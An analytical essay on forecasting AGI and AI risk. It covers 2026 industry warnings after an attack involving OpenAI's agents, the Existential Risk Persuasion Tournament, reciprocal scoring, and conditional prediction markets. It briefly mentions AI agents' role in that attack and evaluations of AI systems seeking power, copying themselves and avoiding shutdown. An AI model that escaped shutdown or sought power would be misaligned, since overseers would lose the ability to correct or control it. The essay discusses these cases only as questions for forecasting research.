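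Several prominent people in AI spoke out about its risks within a week in early September. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and independent evaluators.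 OpenAI's Sam Altman had already told staff he was open to slowing down.

The US government did not follow. At the end of September, major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. President Trump described it as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Associated Press reported that he promised never to "stifle" AI. He argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. Members of both parties had proposed new laws, but Congress was in recess before the November elections.

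### Voters and investors

Most Americans wanted slower AI development before the incidents. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% preferred that companies get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it bad. Among people who took a side, 55 / (55 + 13) = 81% favoured slowing. The questions differ, but the results are similar and don't suggest that the incidents changed many minds about pace.

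The same pollsters found in September that 39% of Americans saw AI's effect on society as negative, up from 36% in August. Sampling error alone could produce a change of that size, since the September poll had 1,277 respondents and the August poll had a similar number. August is also a poor baseline for measuring the attack's effect, because OpenAI had already disclosed its agents' role in July.

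Later polls show widespread concern, but there are no earlier figures to compare them with. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in late September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Many people may have understood the July attack mainly as a computer security problem. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

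Investors reacted sharply in November to an election, not to a warning event. The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on November 5, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress. One of the new senators, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a "full-on pause" in developing the most advanced AI because safety wasn't keeping up. Another, Annie Andrews, had proposed a two-year ban on building data centres to protect local communities. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes much of the voters' anger to the water and energy that data centres use. The fall in share prices is evidence that investors expected restrictions on AI, but not that they expected AI to escape human control.

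### An alarm or an argument

The main evidence for calling these events an alarm is what people in the industry did. A company that pauses training loses money and time, and Hubinger could warn publicly about extinction while still working at Anthropic. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a September Bloomberg article, suggests that people may remember those two months as when "doomer" fears reached the general public. The week of statements in September also resembles the gradual spread of concern that Grace described.

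The attack may not have been the main cause, though. The statements came eight weeks after it but only days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. On July 9, before the attack began, the AI Futures Project had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The employees who signed the July statement were worried about automated research.

People also still disagreed about what the danger was. On TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that centralised control of AI was the biggest danger, and he considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. In Cybernews' survey, 38% of researchers chose malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. A sceptic can treat the July attack as a badly secured test, which is stronger evidence about OpenAI's precautions than about how close AGI is.

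Yudkowsky claimed that no sign would settle how near AGI is. That has held up well, since researchers in October couldn't agree on whether AGI already existed. His claim about embarrassment looks weaker, at least inside the AI companies, where senior people now openly discuss extinction. He had allowed that attitudes might shift somewhat, though. Overall, alarm became more respectable in 2026, but people did not agree on what to do about it.

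Companies may agree about the danger and still be afraid to stop alone, so the lack of a joint slowdown doesn't show that the warnings failed. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Asking companies to commit to a pause that takes effect only if inspectors confirm that their competitors have stopped too would help separate fear of rivals from disagreement about the risk. Companies that refused would probably be less worried than their leaders' statements suggest, or would doubt that the inspections could work.

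Surveys could test the social claim more directly by asking AI researchers every few months whether they support a pause and what share of their colleagues they think support one. Suppose support stays at 55% after an incident, but the average guess about colleagues rises from 30% to 55%. Even if the incident changed nobody's opinion of the risk, it would have done much of what Yudkowsky wanted from a fire alarm, because supporters would have learned how many colleagues agreed with them. If the average guess stayed at 30%, the pluralistic ignorance he described would remain.

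## Whether accuracy on near questions carries over to distant ones

When people draw different conclusions from the same warnings, it helps to know whose forecasts have been more accurate. Milestones seem to make this possible, because most questions about them resolve years before the target event. An observer can score everyone's milestone forecasts, show forecasters where they were too high or too low, and then give more weight to the AGI forecasts of those who did well.

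This method works only if skill on near questions carries over to distant ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, hope that people who choose good early indicators and forecast them well will also do better on risks in 2030 or 2040. They concede that no one knows how fast the links between near and distant events weaken. They also think that forecasters who look only a year or two ahead but update quickly can still help a government adjust its policies in time. That helps more with risks that build up gradually than with work such as alignment research, which may have to start decades before anyone needs the results.

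### Four months of argument

The best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included the question about Nick Bostrom's verdict on AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on particular risks and superforecasters, whose track records are on questions that resolve within about two years. From June to October, the 169 participants made forecasts about global catastrophes and human extinction, along with dozens of events due much sooner. They explained their forecasts and debated them in writing. The institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

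The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some of the reasons may be mundane. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled that many notes looked hasty and that replies often took more than a week. One participant had forgotten the subject by the time replies came. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

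Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them soon. This would explain why the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. But someone who sincerely believes that AI will stay fairly safe until it becomes much more capable would make similar forecasts.

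Milestones can do little to settle a dispute about 2100 unless the two sides expect different things to happen before then. The tournament participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament report that one reader quoted. If both sides give a milestone a 60% chance, its outcome can't favour either of them. If one side gives it 70% and the other 50%, a Yes favours the first side by only 1.4 to 1.

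### How the near forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had settled. The institute's report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

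| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result has a Brier score of 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% scores 1.67, which isn't much better. But the gap is much larger over all four questions together. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would show that the experts gave this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

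The experts' better forecasts on the AI questions look like a strong reason to trust them about AI, and perhaps about AI risk too, but they did worse than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected slower change in both fields, which helped them with climate technology and hurt them with AI. It's hard to say whether the same tendency would make a forecast of AGI more or less accurate.

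On the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical scores, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. These rules would be little help in forecasting AGI, which has no past values to extend.

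The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the near questions with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had done well were about as worried about 2100 as people who had done badly.

This could still hide a modest relationship. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers judge forecasting skill over many questions to reduce the effect of luck. With 38 questions spread over several subjects, luck could still affect scores considerably. If it accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and concern would show up as about 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. One reader of the tournament announcement pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding results elsewhere, including a group called Samotsvety, put AI risk higher than the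 average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and might reflect which people happened to get noticed.

A clear correlation wouldn't have settled the matter either. Even if the most accurate participants had all been worried about AI, we would still have had to assume that being right about 2024 makes a person more likely to be right about 2100. The next group of questions, due in 2030, will test forecasts over a longer period. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a No, which both groups expect, would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1.

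### Searching for questions that would change minds

Perhaps the two sides can work together to find better milestones if ordinary ones don't separate them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group.

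Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

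The participants looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, and the two sides mostly chose different ones. The sceptics said they would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment and alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many capability milestones, which people often discuss as signs of danger, did not rank highly for either group.

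One question that mattered to both the sceptics and the concerned participants was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such abilities.

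Even so, the median sceptic and the median concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart on this measure, and one of the best questions would close that gap by only about 1.2 points on average, or about 5%. The institute comments that when people disagree this much, a single question probably can't bring them much closer, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed.

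The participants' longer forecasts help explain why. Both groups thought AI would probably be better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Most of their disagreement was about what happens after the milestones. They gave fairly similar chances of AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, within the next thousand years: 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

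### Twenty questions that count as two

If each good crux closed 5% of the remaining disagreement, twenty would leave about 36% of the original gap (0.95²⁰). This assumes that each answer provides independent information. The institute says it doesn't know how correlated its questions are, but it expects some of them to be. For example, AI is more likely to be able to write and release software on its own in a world where METR finds power-seeking systems.

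There is a simple formula for what correlation costs. Suppose n questions have equally variable results, and any two of them have a correlation of r. If the variance of one result is s², the variance of their average is

s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent questions would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be just as informative:

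m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, m is 20 / 10.5 = 1.9. Adding more questions hardly helps, because m can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 questions would be equivalent to 6.9 independent ones.

In the earlier example, 1.9 independent cruxes would leave 0.95^1.9 = 91% of the gap in place instead of 36%. At a correlation of 0.5, the four AI questions are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and scaling the evidence down in proportion reduces the experts' advantage on them from 65 to 1 to about 65^(1.6/4), or 5 to 1. This adjustment is rough, and nobody has measured the correlation. But all four surprises were in the same direction, so a forecaster who was wrong about the general pace of AI could easily have missed all four for that reason alone.

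Choosing less similar questions would help, but only up to a point. Karger and colleagues describe asking experts for early warning signs that are highly correlated with a distant outcome but not with one another, and these aims conflict. If each sign has a correlation of c with the outcome, and the signs together are equivalent to m independent questions, then the average of the signs has a correlation of c × √m with the outcome. No correlation can be greater than 1, so m can't be greater than 1/c². Any number of signs with a correlation of 0.7 with AGI would therefore be equivalent to at most about two independent questions. Signs with a correlation of 0.3 could be equivalent to about eleven, but each would be much weaker evidence about AGI.

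Correlation between questions matters more for identifying good forecasters than for judging whether AGI is near, which takes only a few signs that closely track it. One lucky guess about the pace of AI can make someone look skilled on twenty questions.

### When asking changes the answer

Scoring linked questions also assumes that people would give the same forecast of the target event if they had not been asked about the milestones. The 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, which Yudkowsky cites, gives some reason to doubt this. Respondents who first estimated when particular occupations would be automated put full automation 77 years later than those asked about machines doing "every task".

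The first group could have given a later final date merely to stay consistent. But thinking about particular jobs might also have reminded them how many hard cases there are. If ten difficult occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by a certain date, and the chances are independent, the probability that all ten will be automatable by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A person asked about "every task" might think of a typical task and forget that the date depends on the last task to become automatable.

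Sarma and colleagues suggest another explanation, that full automation of labour requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as engineers to build it. Some respondents may have allowed extra time for adoption. However, the question was about what machines could do, so those respondents would have answered a different question. Yudkowsky's explanation, that respondents had no real model of AI progress, is compatible with all of these explanations.

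The gap appeared in more than one survey. According to Sarma and colleagues' study, the medians in a 2022 survey were 2060 for every task and 2164 for full automation of labour. A year later, the first date was 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, so respondents as a group don't seem to have had a stable view of how the two events are related. Framing the question differently could move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stayed the same. To separate the effects of order and wording, a survey could give everyone the same final question but ask only a random half about particular occupations first.

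The format in which people state a probability can also change their estimate. In a survey of the public connected with the persuasion tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wondered whether high estimates of AI risk came only from the percentage format. An institute employee, giving a personal view, replied that the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because experts already had opinions about the risk and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another reader suspected that the examples shown with the question mattered more than the format. Forecasters comparing one group's estimate of 0.12% with another's of 20% should at least check whether both groups would give similar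 answers in odds.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is designed to avoid the long wait for results. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Organisers can score a question about AGI in 2070 as soon as both teams have answered.

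Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers won't necessarily study the question carefully, though the hope is that careful study is the best way to predict what other careful people will say. Suppose three forecasters have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money only if they all give the same number. They might all answer 500 million after serious work, 100 million after a quick search, or zero. None of them could do better by changing their answer alone, so any of these outcomes could be stable. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work, and expects serious work to lead to the same answer, the rest have a reason to do it too. Keeping teammates anonymous can make it harder for friends to agree on an answer in advance.

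Private knowledge is another difficulty, since a forecaster has no reason to use a fact the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is less reassuring for AGI, because companies may keep some of the most important evidence secret. If each person had only a 0.1% chance of learning it, all 50 would miss it about 95% of the time.

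Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions about end-of-month outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters also competed on accuracy. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower numbers are better.

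| Group | Error of central estimate | Error over the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates, and both did better than no scoring. It did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on the range of estimates (p = 0.03). This is encouraging, but every question settled within a month, and people under reciprocal scoring were trying to match a panel that was already good at such questions. The result can't show that the panel would be accurate on a question about AGI.

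In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight. However, nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country didn't adopt, so the study had to rely largely on agreement between the teams in place of a correct answer.

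Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that the method resembles John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the faces they expect others to choose. Forecasters therefore aren't rewarded for predicting reality directly. In Karger and colleagues' model, people also care about the truth for its own sake, so each gives a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose someone thinks an event is 20% likely, expects the other team to say 2%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. Their best answer is

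(1 × 20% + 9 × 2%) / 10 = 3.8%.

The model avoids this result by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so a person's own estimate is also their best guess of what others will say. That assumption fails if a whole group shares the same mistake and some of its members know it.

On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who predicted that a similar team would give AI a 2.3% chance of gold could have had a perfect reciprocal score and a Brier score of 1.91. Somebody who gave AI a 20% chance would have lost the reciprocal contest despite a better Brier score of 1.28. Organisers would have had no sign of a problem until July 2025.

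The same concern applies to the tournament's finding that the participants best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says that scoring people on such predictions identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes, so this finding could be a reason to think the risks are low. But participants' accuracy on resolved questions showed no such relationship with their risk estimates. People may be good at predicting a group's opinion because they share it, and the superforecasters' shared opinion on AI progress was badly wrong.

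Karger and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters both on accuracy and on how well they predict the other team's forecast, which is called a reciprocal score. Whenever organisers ask about an event that will settle years later, they would collect both predictions, then compare the two scores when the event settles. If the people who predicted their peers well in 2026 also turned out to be right about milestones in 2028 and 2030, there would be more reason to trust reciprocal scores on AGI. The comparison would need milestones that don't all depend on the pace of AI, because otherwise one shared mistake could determine the result.

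## Whether prices in linked markets can be read as probabilities

A prediction market prices a distant event long before anyone can score a forecast of it. Linked markets could therefore supply every term in the milestone formula, which needs the chance of the milestone, the chance of AGI if the milestone happens, and the chance of AGI if it doesn't. This works only if each price is close to a probability. Conditional prices are harder to interpret than ordinary ones, and most questions about AGI run for years, which makes any price less reliable.

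### How a conditional market pays

A conditional share pays out only if its condition holds. Suppose a share in "AGI by 2035, if an AI system completes a several-week software project by the end of 2028" costs 50 cents. If a system completes the project in time, the buyer gets $1 if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. If no system completes it in time, the buyer gets the 50 cents back.

Trades are refunded if the milestone isn't reached, so a trader can ignore that case. A trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance if the milestone is reached expects to break even at a price of 50 cents, however likely the milestone is. In principle, the price therefore equals the probability of AGI given the milestone.

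The probability of an event if the condition is not met can come from a second conditional market or be calculated from ordinary markets. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) used a play-money market that put the chance of anyone launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets put the chance of a no-fly zone at 5% and of a launch at 6%. The probability of both was therefore 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.9%, which left 5.1% for a launch without a no-fly zone. Dividing that by the 95% chance of no declaration gives a 5.4% chance of a launch if NATO did not declare one.

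These prices implied that a launch was more than three times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one, surely partly because NATO and Russian planes might clash. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and such leaders might have sent tanks too. The two effects can't be separated using these prices.

### A treaty that looks dangerous

The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments sign a treaty limiting AI training in 80% of the fast futures but only 10% of the slow ones. Without a treaty, the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. The treaty halves both figures. Accurate conditional markets would show

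with the treaty: (0.40 × 10% + 0.05 × 1%) / 0.45 = 9.0%
without it: (0.10 × 20% + 0.45 × 2%) / 0.55 = 5.3%.

The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign it when progress is fast, and fast progress is dangerous.

These prices would be useful to a forecaster. A treaty would be evidence of fast progress, so a forecaster who learns of one should raise the probability of a catastrophe from about 7% to 9%. The same prices would mislead a government deciding whether to sign. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials want to know how their choices would change the outcome, but a conditional market doesn't show this by itself.

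Letting the market make the decision may not help. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed this as a form of government called *futarchy*, in which voters choose the goals and conditional markets choose the policies. Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

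Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if its nature may come out before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. A Manifold user ran this market, with an announcement of B's nature due 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid B up to 90%. That is about what the payouts imply. If traders expect the market to pick the wrong coin 10% of the time even after the announcement, a share in B is worth

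0.59 × 0.90 / (0.59 × 0.90 + 0.41 × 0.10) = 93 cents.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts this result but thinks organisers can avoid the bias. It appears when new information arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He would let people trade on inside knowledge of the decision, and announce its timing just beforehand. For an AI treaty, that would mean letting officials and AI company staff bet on what they know, which few governments would allow.

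Random decisions also remove the bias. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss decides the policy and the bets count; otherwise they don't. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* argues that occasionally canceling a planned change at random is less harmful than making an unplanned one. Neither method is likely to be used for a treaty on AI. The bias mostly doesn't affect capability milestones, because no one uses a market price to decide whether an AI system has completed a software project.

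### Why prices drift from beliefs

**Money tied up for years.** At 4% interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so a trader who gives an event a 90% chance should pay at most

0.90 / 1.04¹⁰ = 61 cents.

The price could be anywhere between 61 and 93 cents, because someone who thinks the event is 90% likely has no reason to trade in that range. They would pay at most 7 cents for a No share, and since Yes and No together cost $1, they would bet against the event only if Yes cost at least 93 cents. They could buy and hope to sell early, but the next buyer would face much the same wait.

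Having to wait for settlement pushes long-dated prices towards the middle. For example, Hillary Clinton had no chance in the 2024 election but could trade at 4 or 5 cents early in the race, because betting against her paid no more than ordinary interest (Economist Writing Every Day, *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*). *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money platforms, favourites are priced too low and outsiders too high long before settlement. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) found a discount even on contracts whose outcome was nearly certain, because winners still had to wait for settlement.

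Platforms can pay interest to offset this. Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in certain markets, and Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions, according to Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*. This should help, but Polymarket can change its rate at any time, and a trader in an AGI market may need to rely on it for decades.

A market with few traders can leave a wrong price uncorrected. Astral Codex Ten describes a small site, Futuur, where the price implied a 25% chance that humans would reach Mars by 2024. Correcting it would have meant tying up $100 for a year to win about $33 in cryptocurrency, so nobody did. Larger trades don't guarantee a more accurate price either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that in Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of over 100 contracts were further from the true frequencies than prices in single-contract trades, though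 this doesn't clearly hold on Polymarket.

An AI company might want a high price on early AGI, and a campaigner for regulation might want a high price on catastrophe. If either pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by correcting it, provided there are enough of them. When Astral Codex Ten spent $200 in play money to push a market from 5% to 95%, other users pushed it back within an hour. On the political site PredictIt, however, a conservative bias lasted for years after many of Clinton's supporters lost their bets in 2016 and left. The site capped each person's bet at $850, so the people who noticed the bias couldn't bet enough to remove it.

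Even honest traders can produce a misleading price. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites the economist Charles Manski's finding that a price doesn't reveal the average belief when traders disagree. Imagine 100 traders with $1 each, of whom 60 give AGI by 2035 a 65% chance and 40 give it 5%. If a Yes share costs 60 cents and a No share costs 40 cents, the first group's $60 buys 100 Yes shares and the second group's $40 buys 100 No shares. The two sides match, so the market settles at 60%, although the average belief is 41%.

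**Unlikely conditions.** Suppose a conditional share costs 50 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 80, and the money is tied up for five years. The bet returns 60% on average if the condition holds and only refunds the stake if it fails. With a 50% chance of the condition holding, the expected gain is 30%, against about 22% from a savings account at 4%. The article on Manifold's coin experiment says such a bet isn't worth making, which seems right for a cautious person, since it has a 10% chance of losing the whole stake. With a 5% chance of the condition holding, the expected gain is only 3%, so traders have no reason to correct the price.

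Unlikely conditions also tend to hold only in unusual circumstances. A commenter on Dynomight's essay imagines a market on cancer treatments in which one option is cutting off the patient's left leg. In 1% of cases, scans will show that this is the best treatment. Traders can safely bid up its price because they get a refund unless the scans show this. A market on what happens if the US government seizes the AI companies has the same problem, because a government that did so would probably have learned something alarming.

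A share that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worthless even to people who are sure it will happen, because nobody would be left to collect. Ignoring interest, a No share is worth $1 in every future where anyone can spend it. Traders who cared only about money would therefore push the price of the extinction share to zero whatever they believed. A loan can get around this because the borrower receives money now. Someone who could borrow $100 for ten years at 4% interest, and repay $148, should agree to repay $185 instead only if they see at least a 20% chance that nobody will be around to collect. But each loan needs a willing lender and shows only one person's opinion.

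Play money and points remove some of these problems.

| Distortion | Play money, as on Manifold | Points, as on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Money tied up | Remains, because the same play money could back other bets | No stake to tie up, but the score comes late |
| Few traders | Remains | Remains, as few forecasters |
| Stake in the story | Remains, and pushing a price costs no real money | Weaker, because a median limits each person's influence |
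| Unlikely conditions | Remains | Remains, because most such forecasts never get a score |
| Winners can't collect | Remains | Remains, because extinction leaves nobody to score |

Manifold's conditional prices for extinction were as high as 66% in May 2026, so its traders can't have been motivated only by winnings, which they couldn't collect if humanity died out. They seem to have been stating their opinions. The resulting prices may be more informative than a price of zero, but traders who are stating opinions have little reason to be careful.

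Markets can still be useful. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* also cites evidence that election markets have beaten polls over long periods, but it adds that good average accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate prices near 0 or 100%. Many questions about AI catastrophe have prices in those ranges.

### Catching contradictions

Linked questions can reveal errors before any of them resolves. AGI is at least as likely as AGI together with a milestone, so

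P(E) ≥ P(E|M) × P(M).

Suppose the software milestone trades at 60 cents, and AGI by 2035 trades at 50 cents in a market conditional on the milestone. Then the probability of AGI by 2035 must be at least 30%. If AGI by 2035 trades at only 25 cents in the unconditional market, a trader can buy one Yes share there for 25 cents, one No share in the conditional market for 50 cents, and half a No share in the milestone for 20 cents, for a total of 95 cents.

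| What happens | Conditional No | Half a milestone No | AGI Yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone and AGI | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Milestone only | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| AGI only | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |
| Neither | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | $1 |

The trader makes at least 5 cents whatever happens, but that is less than two years' interest at 4%, and the money may be tied up until 2035. Even an obvious contradiction between prices can therefore persist in a real-money market.

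Dates must also be consistent, since an event can't happen before another that it requires. Metaculus' stronger AGI question includes an adversarial Turing test as well as the model Ferrari, and its median date in July 2026 was October 2032. In May, the date from Manifold's market on a similar test alone was 2046. Together, these forecasts seem to place the whole set of tasks 14 years before one of its parts.

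Manifold's figure is an average, which a few very late dates can raise, but that doesn't explain this gap. If p is the chance of a pass by the end of 2032, and the latest option is 2049, the average can be at most

2032 × p + 2049 × (1 − p).

This reaches 2046 only if p is at most 3/17, or about 18%. Metaculus forecasters gave a probability of roughly 50% to a system that both passes the test and builds the car.

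Both numbers could be reasonable because the resolution criteria differ. Someone could agree with both if they expect a company to claim success in 2032, which could settle the Metaculus question, but expect no proper test until the 2040s. If the two platforms used the same test and judge, at least one forecast would have to be wrong.

The names of Metaculus' two AGI questions can also mislead. The "weakly general" question has the earlier date, but a system could satisfy the stronger question first, because only the weaker one includes the Atari game. It therefore wouldn't be a contradiction if the order of the dates reversed.

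### Testing AI forecasters for consistency

Checking thousands of linked questions like this is tedious for people but easy for software. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models against ten rules of probability. One is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another is the milestone formula itself. They measure each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the violation is

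−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score about 0.01, the limit for passing. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.06 because a small error matters more near zero.

The models' consistency was related to their accuracy on questions that had since resolved. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including one on conditional probabilities, but other rules gave little information, possibly because some are too easy to satisfy. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

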